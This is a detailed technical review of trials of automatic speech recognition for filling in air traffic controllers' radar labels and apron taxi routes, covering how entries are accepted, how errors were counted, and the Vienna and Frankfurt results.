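Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many correct entries it hides for each wrong one. In the invented example used earlier for display thresholds, checking a correct entry took 1 second, making a manual entry took 4 and repairing a wrong entry took 10. Hiding a wrong entry therefore saves 6 seconds, and hiding a correct one adds 3. The check saves time as long as it hides fewer than two correct entries for each wrong one. If a wrong entry takes 40 seconds to repair, the limit rises to 12.

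A plausibility check can't catch a wrong value that is also plausible. If an arriving aircraft could reasonably descend to either flight level 110 or 120, the check accepts either one. It removes the mistakes that would surprise a controller most, so the remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice.

### Is a missing entry better than a wrong one?

Kleinert and colleagues prefer a missing entry to a wrong one. The number of steps supports this preference when an entry has the wrong type or aircraft, because the controller has to remove the false entry as well as make the correct one.

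Correcting a wrong value can take no more work than entering a missing one. In the Vienna label, overwriting a value takes two clicks, the same as filling a gap. In the simulation pilots' interface, changing one digit of a radio frequency takes less typing than entering the whole command. A wrong value is therefore worse than a gap mainly when the user overlooks it or acts on it before correcting it, although users can also overlook a gap.

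In trials by Helmke and colleagues, simulation pilots often corrected the speech recognition software's errors. The trials ran between August 2023 and April 2024, with simulated en-route traffic over Germany and a speech engine originally trained for Vienna approach. The researchers counted an error as corrected if the simulation pilot fixed it within 30 seconds, or within 60 seconds if the software had shown nothing. In the April 2024 runs, the software made 283 errors, including the times it showed nothing, and the simulation pilots corrected at least 206 of them, or 73%.

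The researchers considered the 23 missing flight levels the most serious of the 77 errors that remained. In most of these cases, the software had not shown a flight level and the simulation pilot had not entered one. In a minority of cases, no entry was necessary because the aircraft had already reached the level. Only five of the 77 errors were wrong flight levels, such as 330 instead of 320.

These numbers show that people do leave gaps unfilled. To tell whether they overlook gaps more often than wrong values, we would also need to know how many of each the software produced. The researchers had not yet done runs without speech recognition, so we don't know whether the simulation pilots would have missed some of the same instructions without it.

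In the same trials, the researchers changed the software between 2023 and April 2024 to recognise more waypoint names. For instructions to fly directly to a waypoint, the recognition rate rose from 18.0% to 40.9%, and the error rate rose from 8.2% to 19.3%. Even so, the share of all commands that stayed uncorrected fell from 7% to 4% over the same period. The researchers had also improved the interface and the recognition of altitudes, so the waypoint change may account for only part of this fall.

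A simulation pilot who does not know the airspace may hear the waypoint name "mobsa" and have no idea what to type, so even an unreliable proposal can help. A controller chose the waypoint and knows its name, so should find gaps easier to fill, provided they notice them. Kleinert and colleagues' conclusion is probably right for entries in the wrong cell or label, but neither study tested it separately for wrong values.

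### When the entry arrives after the controller has started typing

A correct entry can also cause extra work if it comes too late. In the 2019 trial, values often appeared while controllers were already entering them by hand. The software waited for the end of each transmission, so the delay was longest for the first command in a long transmission. For example, if a controller says the flight level in the third second of an eight-second transmission, the cell stays unchanged for the remaining five seconds plus the processing time.

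In the baseline runs of the Braunschweig tower trial, some controllers made their manual entries while speaking. Having to check the software's output instead slowed some of them down. In another tower trial, held in Norway with six Hungarian controllers, only half were positive about the delay. They wanted faster output so they would not have to keep checking the system while they worked.

If both values in such a collision are the same, the controller has only wasted a few clicks. If they differ, the later one may overwrite the earlier one, depending on the software. A wrong value that arrives last could replace a correct manual entry, and the controller would have little reason to check that cell again.

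Once the controller has opened a cell, the software could prevent this by discarding any proposal for that cell from the current transmission or an earlier one. The recognised value could still serve as a check. SESAR JU lists comparing spoken commands with manual inputs among the functions of speech recognition. If the two values differed, the display could flag the difference and leave the manual entry in place. After a recognition mistake, the controller would then only have to dismiss a warning, which would take a moment.

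Kleinert and colleagues saw the delay as a software design problem. They recommended processing speech while the controller is still talking and showing intermediate results when a transmission contains several commands. A newer version of the Nuance engine could already do this. However, early output may change as the software processes more of the sentence. The display should show each value only after the software has finished processing that command, because a controller who has already checked a value may not notice if it changes.

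### What one reject button should discard

Controllers often give several commands in one transmission, and some of the resulting entries may be right and others wrong. In the Braunschweig tower trial, Ohneiser and colleagues counted 7,560 commands in 2,427 transmissions, an average of 3.11. The average was 1.06 in the Norwegian trial, where researchers had asked controllers to use simple phraseology. The display in that trial showed each recognised command in a small window where the controller could accept or reject it, and most of the controllers found this user-friendly. When a transmission contains only one command, the controller can easily tell what the reject button will discard.

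The Vienna label of 2022 had one reject button for all the proposed values and a separate menu for each cell. The invented example below shows why controllers need both. Suppose that a transmission produces three entries and each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.975³ ≈ 0.073.

In 97% of these cases only one of the three entries is wrong, so rejecting them all would also discard two correct ones. If each manual entry takes two clicks, changing only the wrong value takes two clicks, while rejecting all three (one click) and entering them again (six clicks) takes seven.

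If the software gets the callsign wrong, all three entries appear in the wrong label, and the controller needs a button that discards them together. If it gets one entry's type wrong, the controller has to remove that entry and keep the rest. A menu can do this if it includes an option to restore the previous value.

The controller also has to know which entries the button will reject when a label contains entries from more than one transmission. If the controller speaks to the same aircraft twice within a few seconds, rejecting the second set of entries should not silently discard the first. The Braunschweig software could also handle a single transmission addressed to two aircraft. In that case, rejecting the entries for one aircraft should leave the other's label unchanged.

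Correcting or rejecting one entry can also affect another. In the simulation pilots' interface, entering a new flight level erased any climb or descent rate given earlier, and some users then entered a rate they chose themselves. If a controller rejects a false heading that had replaced a waypoint in the label, the waypoint should reappear.

### Correcting by touch, gaze and voice

Most trials compare a whole interface that includes speech recognition with one that does not. An older simulation of Düsseldorf approach, which Ohneiser summarises, also compared correcting the software's output with a mouse to correcting it with swipes and taps on a touch device.

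The average NASA-TLX workload score was 74.2 when controllers corrected speech recognition entries with the mouse and 78.5 when they used touch, compared with 87.0 when they entered everything by mouse without speech recognition. Workload was therefore lower with the mouse, but other measurements favoured touch. Controllers using touch needed 15% less time for a secondary task, there were 7.5% fewer mismatches between labels and instructions, and the mismatches lasted 10 seconds less. Touch may therefore have made correction somewhat more effective. The differences between the two methods are small, and Ohneiser gives no significance tests for them.

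In early experiments, touch menus appeared over the radar picture, where the menus and the user's hand and arm could hide too much information. Gestures on a separate device worked better, especially if users could make them without looking.

With TriControl, another prototype in Ohneiser's 2026 thesis, the controller looks at an aircraft to select it, swipes to choose the command type, says only the value and then taps to confirm the command. Fourteen German controllers tested it, and the results suggested that it could make entries up to 15% faster than conventional manual input. However, some controllers were slower with it and may have needed more training.

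TriControl is for entering commands, but the same division could suit corrections. A controller could look at the right aircraft to move a misplaced command there, or swipe to change a wrong command type, and keep the correct parts. This would remove most of the work of correcting the two most disruptive failures in the ranking.

Eye tracking might also prevent some wrong-aircraft errors, because controllers tend to look at an aircraft before they speak to its pilot. In a simulation with two controllers, the software used gaze data to predict the three aircraft the controller was most likely to address next. This reduced the prediction error rate by a factor of 25. These predictions could help the software choose between DLH446 and DLH457, although two controllers are too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

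Correction by voice is harder to arrange. Karlsson objects that the software might get the correction wrong too. Also, if the controller repeats "flight level two hundred" on the radio to correct the label, the crew may take it for a new instruction.

A separate key could send the correction to the software alone. In the third of the tower trials, six Italian controllers in Rome tested a prototype with such a key, which let them highlight a callsign without transmitting. They advised against separate keys for the software and the radio because this added another possible source of error. With voice correction, if a controller pressed the software key by mistake, an instruction meant for the crew would reach only the software, and the label would show a clearance that the crew had never heard.

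## What happens to a wrong entry that nobody rejects?

When a controller leaves a proposed entry alone, the software cannot detect whether the controller has checked it or never looked at it. The interface therefore needs a rule for entries that get no response. If the controller overlooks a wrong entry, this rule determines whether the label takes the false value or keeps the old one.

### Three rules for accepting an entry

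Under the simplest rule, an entry is valid as soon as it appears and stays valid unless the controller changes it, so the controller only has to act on mistakes. Kleinert and colleagues asked for roughly this in their 2019 simulations. The drawback is that a false value counts as valid from the moment it appears, even if the controller removes it shortly afterwards.

Under a stricter rule, an entry becomes valid only after the controller confirms it, for example by clicking an accept button. A false value then can't become valid just because the controller was looking elsewhere. But every transmission needs an extra click, and a controller who is too busy to click loses the correct entries too. Controllers may also start clicking out of habit, without reading. When nearly all entries are correct, they will rarely approve a mistake this way and might never notice when they do.

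Under the third rule, an entry remains a proposal for a set time, then becomes valid if the controller has done nothing. This takes no more work than the first rule, and a controller who reacts in time prevents a false value from becoming valid. The rule fails when the controller is attending to something else throughout that time. A shorter delay makes this more likely, but a longer one holds back correct values that other software could use.

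| Rule | What the controller has to do | An overlooked wrong entry | An overlooked correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at once | Correct mistakes | Is valid from the start | Is valid from the start |
| Valid after confirmation | Confirm every correct entry and correct mistakes | Never becomes valid | Never becomes valid, so the label has a gap |
| Valid after a delay | Correct mistakes, if possible before the delay ends | Becomes valid when the delay ends | Becomes valid when the delay ends |

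The delay can also last until the next command arrives, as it did in Karlsson's 1990 program. This gives controllers the least time to check when they are talking the most. If a transmission contained three commands, the first two would become valid almost immediately.

### From purple to green in the Vienna label

The 2022 simulation of Vienna approach used the third rule, with a delay of ten seconds. Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues describe it in a 2023 paper, *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, which Helmke and Ohneiser reprint. A command went through these steps:

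1. The label shows the aircraft's current clearances in light green.
2. The controller speaks, and the software writes the recognised values into their cells in purple. A green accept button and a yellow reject button appear in the top line of the label.
3. The controller can accept all the purple values with one button or reject them all with the other. To change a single value, the controller clicks its cell and picks another from a drop-down menu.
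4. If the controller does not react, the display accepts the purple values after ten seconds.
5. Accepted values turn light green, like the aircraft's other clearances.

The last step removes the only sign that an entry came from the software and might need checking. A controller who sees the label after fifteen seconds can still overwrite a false value, but has no particular reason to doubt it. Ahrenhold and colleagues describe only one colour for accepted values, so an entry that a controller has read and approved looks the same as one that nobody has read.

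Some proposals were also hard to see during the ten seconds. The first three lines of the label were always visible, but the fourth appeared only when the controller moved the mouse over the label. It contained the rate of climb or descent, the clearance for the final approach and the change to a new radio frequency. When a proposal in the fourth line was hidden, the two buttons in the top line still showed that the label contained one.

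Ten seconds was also short compared with the pace of the work. In the supported runs, the controllers gave 6,384 commands that belonged in a label cell during 14 hours of simulation, or one about every eight seconds. At that average rate, a controller would give at least one more command, often to another aircraft, before the previous entry became valid. The controller also had to listen to the crew's readback during this time.

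### Where the ten seconds came from

Ahrenhold and colleagues refer to two earlier trials for the length of the delay. One, a 2019 simulation by Kleinert and colleagues, tested a single interface and so did not compare different delays. The other, in 2015, used simulated approaches to Düsseldorf.

*Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2017) describes preliminary trials of the Düsseldorf interface in July and September 2015. The display rejected a recognised command if the controller did not accept or reject it within 20 seconds. Most of the controllers asked the researchers to reverse this default because the software made so few mistakes. In the main trials that November and December, the display accepted commands automatically after 20 seconds.

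Automatic acceptance therefore began as a request from users. The researchers changed the default between two rounds of trials but do not report how many false or missing entries remained with each version. The Vienna trial then halved the delay, but Ahrenhold and colleagues do not explain why.

The controllers' request makes sense if wrong entries are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 entries appear, 25 of them are wrong, and the controller leaves one in five unchecked. Automatic acceptance lets through 5 wrong values, while automatic rejection blocks those 5 but also discards 195 correct ones. Automatic rejection is better only if a wrong value does more than 39 times as much harm as a missing one.

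The case for automatic rejection is stronger when the software is less accurate. At the lowest recognition rate in the 2019 simulations, about one displayed entry in seven could be wrong. Automatic rejection would then be better if a false value did more than six times as much harm as a missing one. The example also assumes that the default doesn't affect how controllers behave. Controllers who know that correct entries will disappear unless accepted would probably accept more of them, which would mean more clicking.

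### Twelve controllers and 48 runs

The main Vienna trial ran from September to November 2022 in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig, after two preparatory rounds. Twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service, took part. They were 32 years old on average and had one to 20 years of experience.

Each controller guided arrivals to a single runway, with no departures, emergencies or bad weather. One person was responsible for four adjacent approach sectors and the terminal area around the airport. After a training run, each controller worked four runs of 35 minutes, two with 30 arrivals an hour and two with 42. At each traffic level, the controller did one baseline run, entering every command by mouse, and one supported run. This gave 24 baseline runs and 24 supported runs, or 14 hours of each.

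People tend to do better the second time they work the same traffic, so the order of the runs matters. The researchers planned for half of the controllers to start with speech recognition, but seven started with it and five without because a technical problem forced a run to be repeated. The researchers corrected the results for practice by comparing everyone's first and second runs. This correction had little effect on the label errors, changing no count by more than 1.3.

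The controllers also had a second task, a colour-naming test that was available on a touchscreen for ten minutes of each run to measure workload. The test may have drawn their attention away from the labels. If so, it probably increased the number of overlooked errors in both kinds of run.

### How the researchers counted label errors

To find out which errors stayed in the labels, Ahrenhold and colleagues had to know what every cell should have contained throughout each run. They considered a live tally, like the expert's in the 2019 trial, too inaccurate because an observer would have to understand every transmission on first hearing and compare it with the label. People who hear speech only once typically get 4% to 11% of the words wrong.

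The researchers reconstructed the correct labels afterwards. During the run, the simulator had recorded every mouse click that changed a cell. The researchers transcribed everything the controllers had said and wrote down the commands by hand in the standard format. They fed these commands into the software that fills the labels, as if speech recognition had worked perfectly. This produced a second set of labels with the correct contents, which a program compared with the labels from the actual run. Whenever the researchers found a mistake in their annotations, they could fix it and repeat the comparison.

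The program counted a value as missing if the controller had said it but the cell did not contain it, and as false if the cell contained it but the controller had not said it. One mistake could count as both. If the controller said 250 knots and the cell showed 240, then 250 was missing and 240 was false.

The method's main strength is that it treats baseline and supported runs alike. It also finds errors that the controllers never noticed, which a questionnaire would miss. However, the published totals combine entries that a controller accepted with a click and entries that the display accepted after ten seconds, so they can't show how many of the remaining false values became valid because nobody reacted.

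### What stayed wrong in the supported runs

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that the software failed to fill in 7.5% of the commands correctly, and that the controllers corrected only about half of these. That left 219 of about 6,400 commands (3.4%) still wrong or missing in the labels, or about nine in each 35-minute run.

The figure of one half is approximate. If the software failed on 7.5% of 6,384 commands, it failed on about 479. Subtracting 219 leaves 260, or 54% of the failures. But the 219 are errors in cells, made up of 147 missing values and 72 false ones. A wrong speed can count as both, so the errors may have affected fewer than 219 commands.

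The controllers also seem to have corrected fewer commands by hand than this calculation suggests. Across all the supported runs, they made only 126 clicks that entered a value in a cell. The other failures were probably resolved in different ways. A controller could reject a false entry without choosing a new value, or repeat a command that the software then recognised. Some missed commands may also have repeated a value already in the cell.

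An error rate of 2.4% corresponds to about 153 wrong commands in the supported runs, and 72 false values remained. If recognition errors caused all 72, nearly half of the wrong entries stayed in the labels. This is a rough estimate, and the true share may be lower because a false value can have other causes. For example, if the software misses an instruction that cancels a speed limit, the old speed stays in the label and counts as false. Even so, the estimate suggests that the controllers did not reliably check the purple values.

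### Was the baseline 617 errors or 736?

To show that safety had not fallen, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues compare the 3.4% with the baseline runs, in which the controllers made every entry themselves. They report that 11.6% of commands (617 of 6,320) were wrong or missing in those runs, but 617 out of 6,320 is 9.8%.

The detailed figures show that the percentage is correct for this count and the 617 is a mistake. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023) first published these figures in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*, and Ahrenhold and colleagues reproduce them cell by cell. In total, the baseline runs had 628 missing and 108 false values, which makes 736 errors, or 11.6% of 6,320. The errors in the supported runs add up to exactly 219.

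The paper by Ahrenhold and colleagues has a smaller inconsistency. Its text reports 145 false values in the baseline runs, but the cells add up to 108. A count of 145 would give an error rate of 12.2%, so 108 fits the published percentage better.

A more important problem is that the first count treated some normal practice as error. Ahrenhold and colleagues therefore revised it in three ways:

- If a cell contained the wrong value, they counted one error instead of two.
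- They stopped expecting an entry for 2,600 feet, the altitude at which aircraft join the final approach, because controllers did not instruct it separately after clearing an aircraft for the approach.
- They stopped expecting a heading entry when the controller gave the heading together with the approach clearance.

The last change alone removed more than 240 missing headings from the baseline. The table shows both counts.

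| | Baseline runs | Supported runs |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that belong in a cell | 6,317 | 6,384 |
| First count: missing values | 628 | 147 |
| First count: false values | 108 | 72 |
| First count: all errors | 736 (11.7%) | 219 (3.4%) |
| Revised count: missing values | 380 | 130 |
| Revised count: false values | 65 | 68 |
| Revised count: all errors | 445 (7.0%) | 198 (3.1%) |

The 11.7% in the table is the same result as the published 11.6%, calculated with the exact number of commands. The revised count is the fairer comparison because it leaves out entries that nobody should have expected. Speech recognition cut errors by a little more than half on the revised count and by 70% on the first. Ahrenhold and colleagues mix the two counts in their conclusion, where they write that errors fell "by a factor of more than two" but give the percentages as 11% and 4%.

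The abstract of a later journal article on this research, *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2024), reports fewer wrong or missing inputs with speech recognition but gives no percentage. It concludes that the technology "could potentially improve safety", which is more cautious than the title of the 2023 conference paper, which stated that it increases safety.

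### Entries that Vienna controllers do not normally make

Even the revised baseline includes work that was new to the controllers. Austro Control designed the trial so that they had to enter every command, which their normal system does not require. Ahrenhold and colleagues write that Vienna controllers do not normally enter the arrival route they have assigned, and explain the headings missing from the baseline runs in the same way.

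The next table breaks down the errors in the revised count by command type. It combines missing and false values, and each percentage is a share of the commands of that type.

| Command | Baseline errors | Supported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 69 (3.5%) | 34 (1.7%) |
| Speed | 85 (7.7%) | 19 (1.6%) |
| Heading | 112 (12.0%) | 23 (2.6%) |
| Waypoint | 40 (6.7%) | 42 (7.0%) |
| Arrival route | 101 (33.6%) | 23 (8.0%) |
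| Rate of descent | 15 (23.8%) | 6 (9.4%) |
| Approach clearance or new frequency | 25 (1.8%) | 49 (3.6%) |

(The columns differ from the published totals by two errors, probably because of rounding.)

Headings and arrival routes account for nearly half of the baseline errors. Without them, the error rate is 4.6% in the baseline runs and 2.9% in the runs supported by speech recognition. The difference is less than two percentage points, compared with eight in the first count.

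The controllers also used an unfamiliar display. They told the researchers that it needed many clicks and lacked some functions of their usual system, and that they were handling more traffic than they normally would alone. These conditions applied to both kinds of run, but they probably caused more errors in the baseline runs, where controllers made every entry with the mouse.

European safety rules require evidence that a change leaves operations at least as safe as before, so for that purpose speech recognition should be compared with Vienna's current practice, where controllers skip some entries and other software presumably does not rely on them. The trial's baseline was instead to enter every command by mouse. That baseline is fair if controllers will have to record every command digitally anyway, which Ahrenhold and colleagues want air navigation services to do in future. In that case,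 the trial compares the two realistic methods and shows that mouse entry leaves more errors than speech recognition.

The strongest evidence for speech recognition comes from altitude and speed commands, which both showed a statistically significant improvement. Ahrenhold and colleagues do not list either as an entry that Vienna controllers normally skip. They found no systematic reason for the 70 missing or wrong speeds in the baseline runs, and assume that the controllers were sometimes too busy to enter the speeds.

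### Fewer gaps, but about as many false values

A missing value often leaves the label showing an out-of-date instruction that the controller did give, while a false value can show an instruction that nobody gave to that crew. A single error rate does not distinguish between these two errors.

In the Vienna trial, speech recognition filled many gaps that controllers would have left, but it did not reduce the number of false values. In the revised count, missing values fell from 380 to 130, while false values went from 65 to 68.

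The revised count lists a wrong value as "missing" if it replaced one the controller had spoken, so this comparison leaves out some false values. The first count includes all false values, which fell from 108 to 72. Some of the 108 were probably mouse slips, such as picking 240 knots instead of 250. Speech recognition seems to have removed many of these slips but introduced other mistakes.

False values also became more common in some cells and less common in others. In the revised count, false speeds fell from 15 to 2 and false arrival routes from 11 to 1, but false waypoints rose from 11 to 24, false headings from 4 to 10 and false altitudes from 11 to 15. The rise in false altitudes depends on the counting method, since the first count shows a fall from 20 to 16. The numbers are also small, so the safest conclusion is that the trial found no clear change in false altitudes.

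The labels were clearly safer with speech recognition if a false value does the same harm as a missing one. But if a false value does much more harm, most of the benefit disappears, because the number of false values hardly changed. Neither Ahrenhold and colleagues nor Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues weight the two kinds of error when they compare the runs.

### Errors in the hidden line

Approach clearances and frequency changes were the only type of entry that got significantly worse with speech recognition. Missing values rose from 13 to 34 and false values from 12 to 15. Ahrenhold and colleagues attribute this to the label's fourth line, which controllers could see only when they pointed at the label with the mouse.

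In the baseline runs, controllers had to point at the label to make these entries. In the supported runs they had less reason to, because the software usually made the entry for them. When it failed to, they often did not notice that the entry was missing. This fits the idea that controllers can only check an entry if it is visible.

This is still not proof, because the rate of descent was also in the fourth line and its errors fell from 15 to 6. That fall may be due to chance, since there were only about 60 rate-of-descent commands in each kind of run. The software may also have recognised some types of command better than others.

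### What the trial cannot show about the ten-second rule

Every supported run in Vienna used the same two buttons and ten-second delay, so the trial compared the whole interface with manual entry. It did not test whether automatic acceptance leaves more false values than confirmation would, or whether a 20-second delay would have been better.

In the Düsseldorf trial, eight German and Austrian controllers used a system that automatically accepted speech recognition entries after 20 seconds. When they handled the complete approach, the share of commands missing from the labels fell from 12.1% with the mouse alone to 4.9% with speech recognition. When they handled only the final part of the approach, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

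Two controllers strongly affected these averages. With the mouse alone, they did not enter 25.9% and 23.4% of their commands in the complete approach. Without these two controllers, the averages are 8.0% and 5.1%. Both did their mouse run before their run with speech recognition, so practice may explain part of their improvement. In the final approach, three of the eight controllers missed more entries with speech recognition than without it. Helmke and colleagues counted only missing entries, so the trial doesn't show how many false values automatic acceptance let through.

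The two trials can't be used to compare 20 seconds with 10 because they had different software, airspace and displays, and the researchers counted errors differently.

To test the rule itself, researchers would have to keep the software and the label the same and change only what happens when the controller does nothing. A trial the size of the one in Vienna might still be too small. Its 24 supported runs left 72 false values. If researchers split those runs equally between two rules, they would expect about 36 false values under each, and a difference of ten or fifteen could easily be chance. They could get a clearer answer by inserting wrong entries and recording which ones the controllers caught. Logging whether a click or the timer accepted each value would also help.

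### The argument that other tools catch the rest

Ahrenhold and colleagues do not rely on controllers to catch every mistake. They believe that the safety nets control centres already have, including monitoring aids and conflict warnings, would prevent any critical event. They also suggest using eye tracking to find entries that the controller has not looked at, and then drawing attention to them.

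Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues make a similar argument in their safety assessment. Three controllers, the designers and safety experts held a workshop on what could happen after each kind of recognition failure. The assessment normally limits how often a hazard may occur, according to how serious its effects could be. A hazard that could lead to an accident must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The group judged that recognition failures had no significant effect on safety, partly because of the existing tools, so no such limit applied. The requirement for an error rate below 2.5% is instead based on what controllers need to work well.

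The argument is reasonable for the aircraft's actual path, because the crew follows the spoken instruction and not the label. If the label shows 120 and the crew correctly stays at 160, a monitoring aid can help the controller find the false entry.

The safety nets support only the claim that the remaining errors are tolerable, not that speech recognition makes operations safer, because current operations already have these safety nets. Ahrenhold and colleagues do not report how many of the 219 errors such tools would have caught. The tools would probably have missed some. For instance, a tool that compares the aircraft's path with the label cannot detect a missing frequency change, because a frequency change does not alter the path.

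## What if other systems act on an entry before it is corrected?

In the 2019 simulations with Prague and Vienna controllers, a recognised handover changed only the colour of the callsign, with no value displayed. A little later, the system transferred the flight to the next working position. Kleinert and colleagues write that the controllers had enough time to reject a false handover, but do not give the time in seconds.

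A false flight level is easier to correct than a false transfer. If no other system has used the level, the controller only has to overwrite it. After a false transfer, the flight has to come back from the other working position, and the controller there may already have started to deal with it.

A wrong entry can also spread through an arrival manager, the software that plans the order in which aircraft land. *Air Traffic Controller Support by Speech Recognition* (Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that connected speech recognition to such a program. Working out a controller's intentions from radar data can take up to 30 seconds, but the spoken command is available sooner.

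Suppose the controller tells DLH457 to slow down, but the speech recognition software enters the speed for DLH446. The arrival manager software may then calculate a later landing time for DLH446 and move another flight ahead of it. If the controller corrects the label at once, the arrival manager can recalculate the sequence. But if the controller has already turned an aircraft to fit the wrong sequence, correcting the label does not undo the turn. Radar data would show that DLH446 had not slowed down, but this might take half a minute.

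An interface can delay an entry, as in 2019, or let other systems act on it immediately and give the controller a way to reverse the effects. Helmke and Ohneiser summarise a simulation of remote towers with ten Lithuanian and Austrian controllers, in which the system automatically accepted recognised commands and sent them to the digital air traffic control system. The most detailed account of immediate action comes from Frankfurt Airport.

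### Taxi routes at Frankfurt

Apron controllers direct aircraft between their parking positions and the runways, but not on the runways. According to DLRmagazine's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*, apron controllers at Frankfurt would have to enter every spoken taxi clearance by mouse or keyboard from 2024. This would make operations safer but add a lot of work.

The entries go into a surface guidance system, which shows the aircraft on a map of the airport and can use their stored routes to check whether each one goes where the controller sent it. DLR, the manufacturer ATRiCS and the airport operator Fraport connected speech recognition to a commercial system of this type and tested it in Fraport's training simulator in the summer of 2022. *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues) reports the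 first results. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, including the safety analysis.

### One transmission, four changes on the map

One example is a transmission to Lufthansa flight DLH422. The controller greets the crew, tells them to let an oncoming Air France Airbus A321 pass, and adds "continue november eight lima hold short lima six", which means they should taxi along taxiways N8 and L and stop before L6.

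In the example, the speech-to-text engine makes several mistakes, such as "four to two" for "four two two" and "air frans" for "air france". The software can still extract five commands for DLH422:

- a greeting
- give way to an oncoming Air France A321
- continue taxiing
- taxi via N8 and L
- hold short of L6.

The surface guidance system ignores the greeting. The controller did not give a callsign for the A321, which the crew can see for themselves, so the system searches the traffic for a matching aircraft and finds AFR2AD. It carries out the command to continue only after the two aircraft have passed each other.

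The display then highlights the symbol of DLH422 on the controller's map, puts a give-way symbol between the two aircraft, draws the route along N8 and L, and marks a stop at L6. The controller can accept, reject or change the give-way symbol, the route or the stop. If they are right, the controller does not have to do anything.

The software can fail on any of the four commands in a transmission like this one. In recordings from the trial, it recognised 69.6% of give-way commands, 95.4% of commands to continue, 86.9% of taxi routes and 89.3% of hold-short commands. If the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about half the time (0.696 × 0.954 × 0.869 × 0.893 ≈ 0.52). It did worst on give-way commands, getting 10.2% wrong and missing 20.3%, because controllers phrase them in many ways and the developers had not covered all the phrasings.

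### Contradictory and incomplete commands

The speech software discards some commands before the surface guidance system can act on them. An aircraft cannot taxi to two parking positions at once, so if the software extracts two destinations from one transmission, it drops both. If it extracts a destination together with a pushback, in which a tug pushes the aircraft away from its stand, the software keeps the pushback and drops the destination, which is usually the mistake.

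Dropping both destinations may discard a correct one. To choose between them, the speech software would need detailed knowledge of the airport's layout. The surface guidance system usually has this knowledge, so Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues consider it better able to choose.

The surface guidance system also checks whether commands are plausible. For example, it ignores a command that would send an arriving aircraft to a runway and shows the controller a message. It also discards commands for flights that the speaker's working position does not control, so if the software confuses a callsign with that of a colleague's flight, the colleague's flight keeps its route. This does not help when the same controller is responsible for both flights.

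Some commands have to wait for the rest of the transmission. When a controller gives a new destination, the system calculates a route, but the controller's next words may name the taxiways to use. The system therefore shows the new route only after it has received the taxiways or the transmission has ended.

### Making the results visible

An early version of the display listed every recognised command in a table, which the developers removed from the controllers' screens because it distracted them without helping. In the final version, a recognised route, stop or give-way instruction looks the same on the map as one that the controller has entered by hand, so controllers have less to learn. They can tell from the highlighted aircraft symbol that speech recognition made the change. If several commands take effect in quick succession, the display can highlight several aircraft.

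A transfer to another working position is hard to see even when the controller makes it by hand, so the developers added extra feedback for it. The display also shows when the software has recognised no command. This removes some of the uncertainty of the 2019 simulations, where an unchanged label could mean the software was still working.

### Undo for a handover, override for a route

Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues call handover the most critical command. If a recognition error causes the system to transfer a flight by mistake, the system discards everything the first controller says to that flight afterwards, because the flight now belongs to another working position.

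The Frankfurt display always offered an undo button that returned a handed-over flight with one click. But if a controller noticed a false handover only after giving the flight three more commands, they would probably still have to enter the three discarded commands by hand after undoing it. The 2019 design avoids this problem if the controller notices the false handover before the transfer, but it also delays correct handovers.

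Undo did not work well for taxi routes. One taxi command can clear the aircraft to move, change its route and cancel an earlier instruction to stop, so it isn't obvious which of these changes an undo button should reverse. The aircraft may also have passed the junction where the old route turned off. In the preliminary simulations, users found it easier to replace the wrong route by choosing the right one straight away.

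An override also has to undo the side effects of the wrong entry. In an invented example, DLH422 has an instruction to stop before L6, and the software then wrongly recognises a new route and cancels the stop. If the controller redraws the old route, the map will still be wrong unless the system restores the stop or the controller notices that it is missing and re-enters it.

### Recognition for the controller, the simulation, both or neither

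In a simulator, a recognised command can update the controller's display, steer the simulated aircraft, or do both. The researchers switched these two uses on and off separately. The table shows the four combinations and how many runs of each they planned per day.

| | Controllers make entries by hand | Recognition makes the controllers' entries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation pilots make entries by hand | Neither: 1 run | Controller's display only: 1 run |
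| Recognition makes the simulation pilots' entries | Simulation only: 2 runs | Both: 2 runs |

When speech recognition controlled the simulated aircraft, the simulation pilots only had to read back the instructions and correct mistakes. The controllers' and simulation pilots' systems processed each command independently, so if both received the same wrong route, correcting it on the controller's map would not by itself have changed the aircraft's path.

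Helmke and colleagues tested a later, more cautious interface for simulation pilots, in which the simulator carries out a recognised command only after the simulation pilot has accepted or changed it.

Fourteen apron controllers took part in the Frankfurt trial, one of them twice, in teams of three over five days. About half had already tried the system in earlier simulations. The controllers in each team covered the east, centre and west of the apron, each with a simulation pilot. Each run lasted 30 minutes and had 106 aircraft, as many as Frankfurt would realistically handle in a full hour at its busiest in 2019. The extra traffic made up for tasks the simulation left out, such as directing towed aircraft.

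### The recognition rate that the controllers experienced

The published recognition rate of 91.8% is higher than the rate the controllers saw. During the runs, the software did not receive the microphone switch signal and sometimes cut transmissions in the wrong place. The researchers later reprocessed the recordings with the correct boundaries.

| | During the runs | Processed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
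| Commands recognised | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Commands wrong | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Commands missed | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Callsigns recognised | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Callsigns wrong | 2.3% | 1.3% |

The researchers aimed to recognise more than 90% of commands and 97% of callsigns, with fewer than 5% of commands and 2% of callsigns wrong. They count all four targets as met based on the later figures, but the live figures met only the target for wrong commands.

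The later figures are a reasonable estimate of how accurate the software would be with access to the microphone switch, which a control room could provide. However, the controllers' workload, awareness and trust scores come from runs in which the software was less accurate.

### Inputs, workload, awareness and trust

With speech recognition, the controllers made 15% as many manual inputs as without it, and the simulation pilots made 40% as many. These figures include corrections. The controllers' handover inputs fell to about 6% of the number made without recognition, and their routing inputs fell to 21%.

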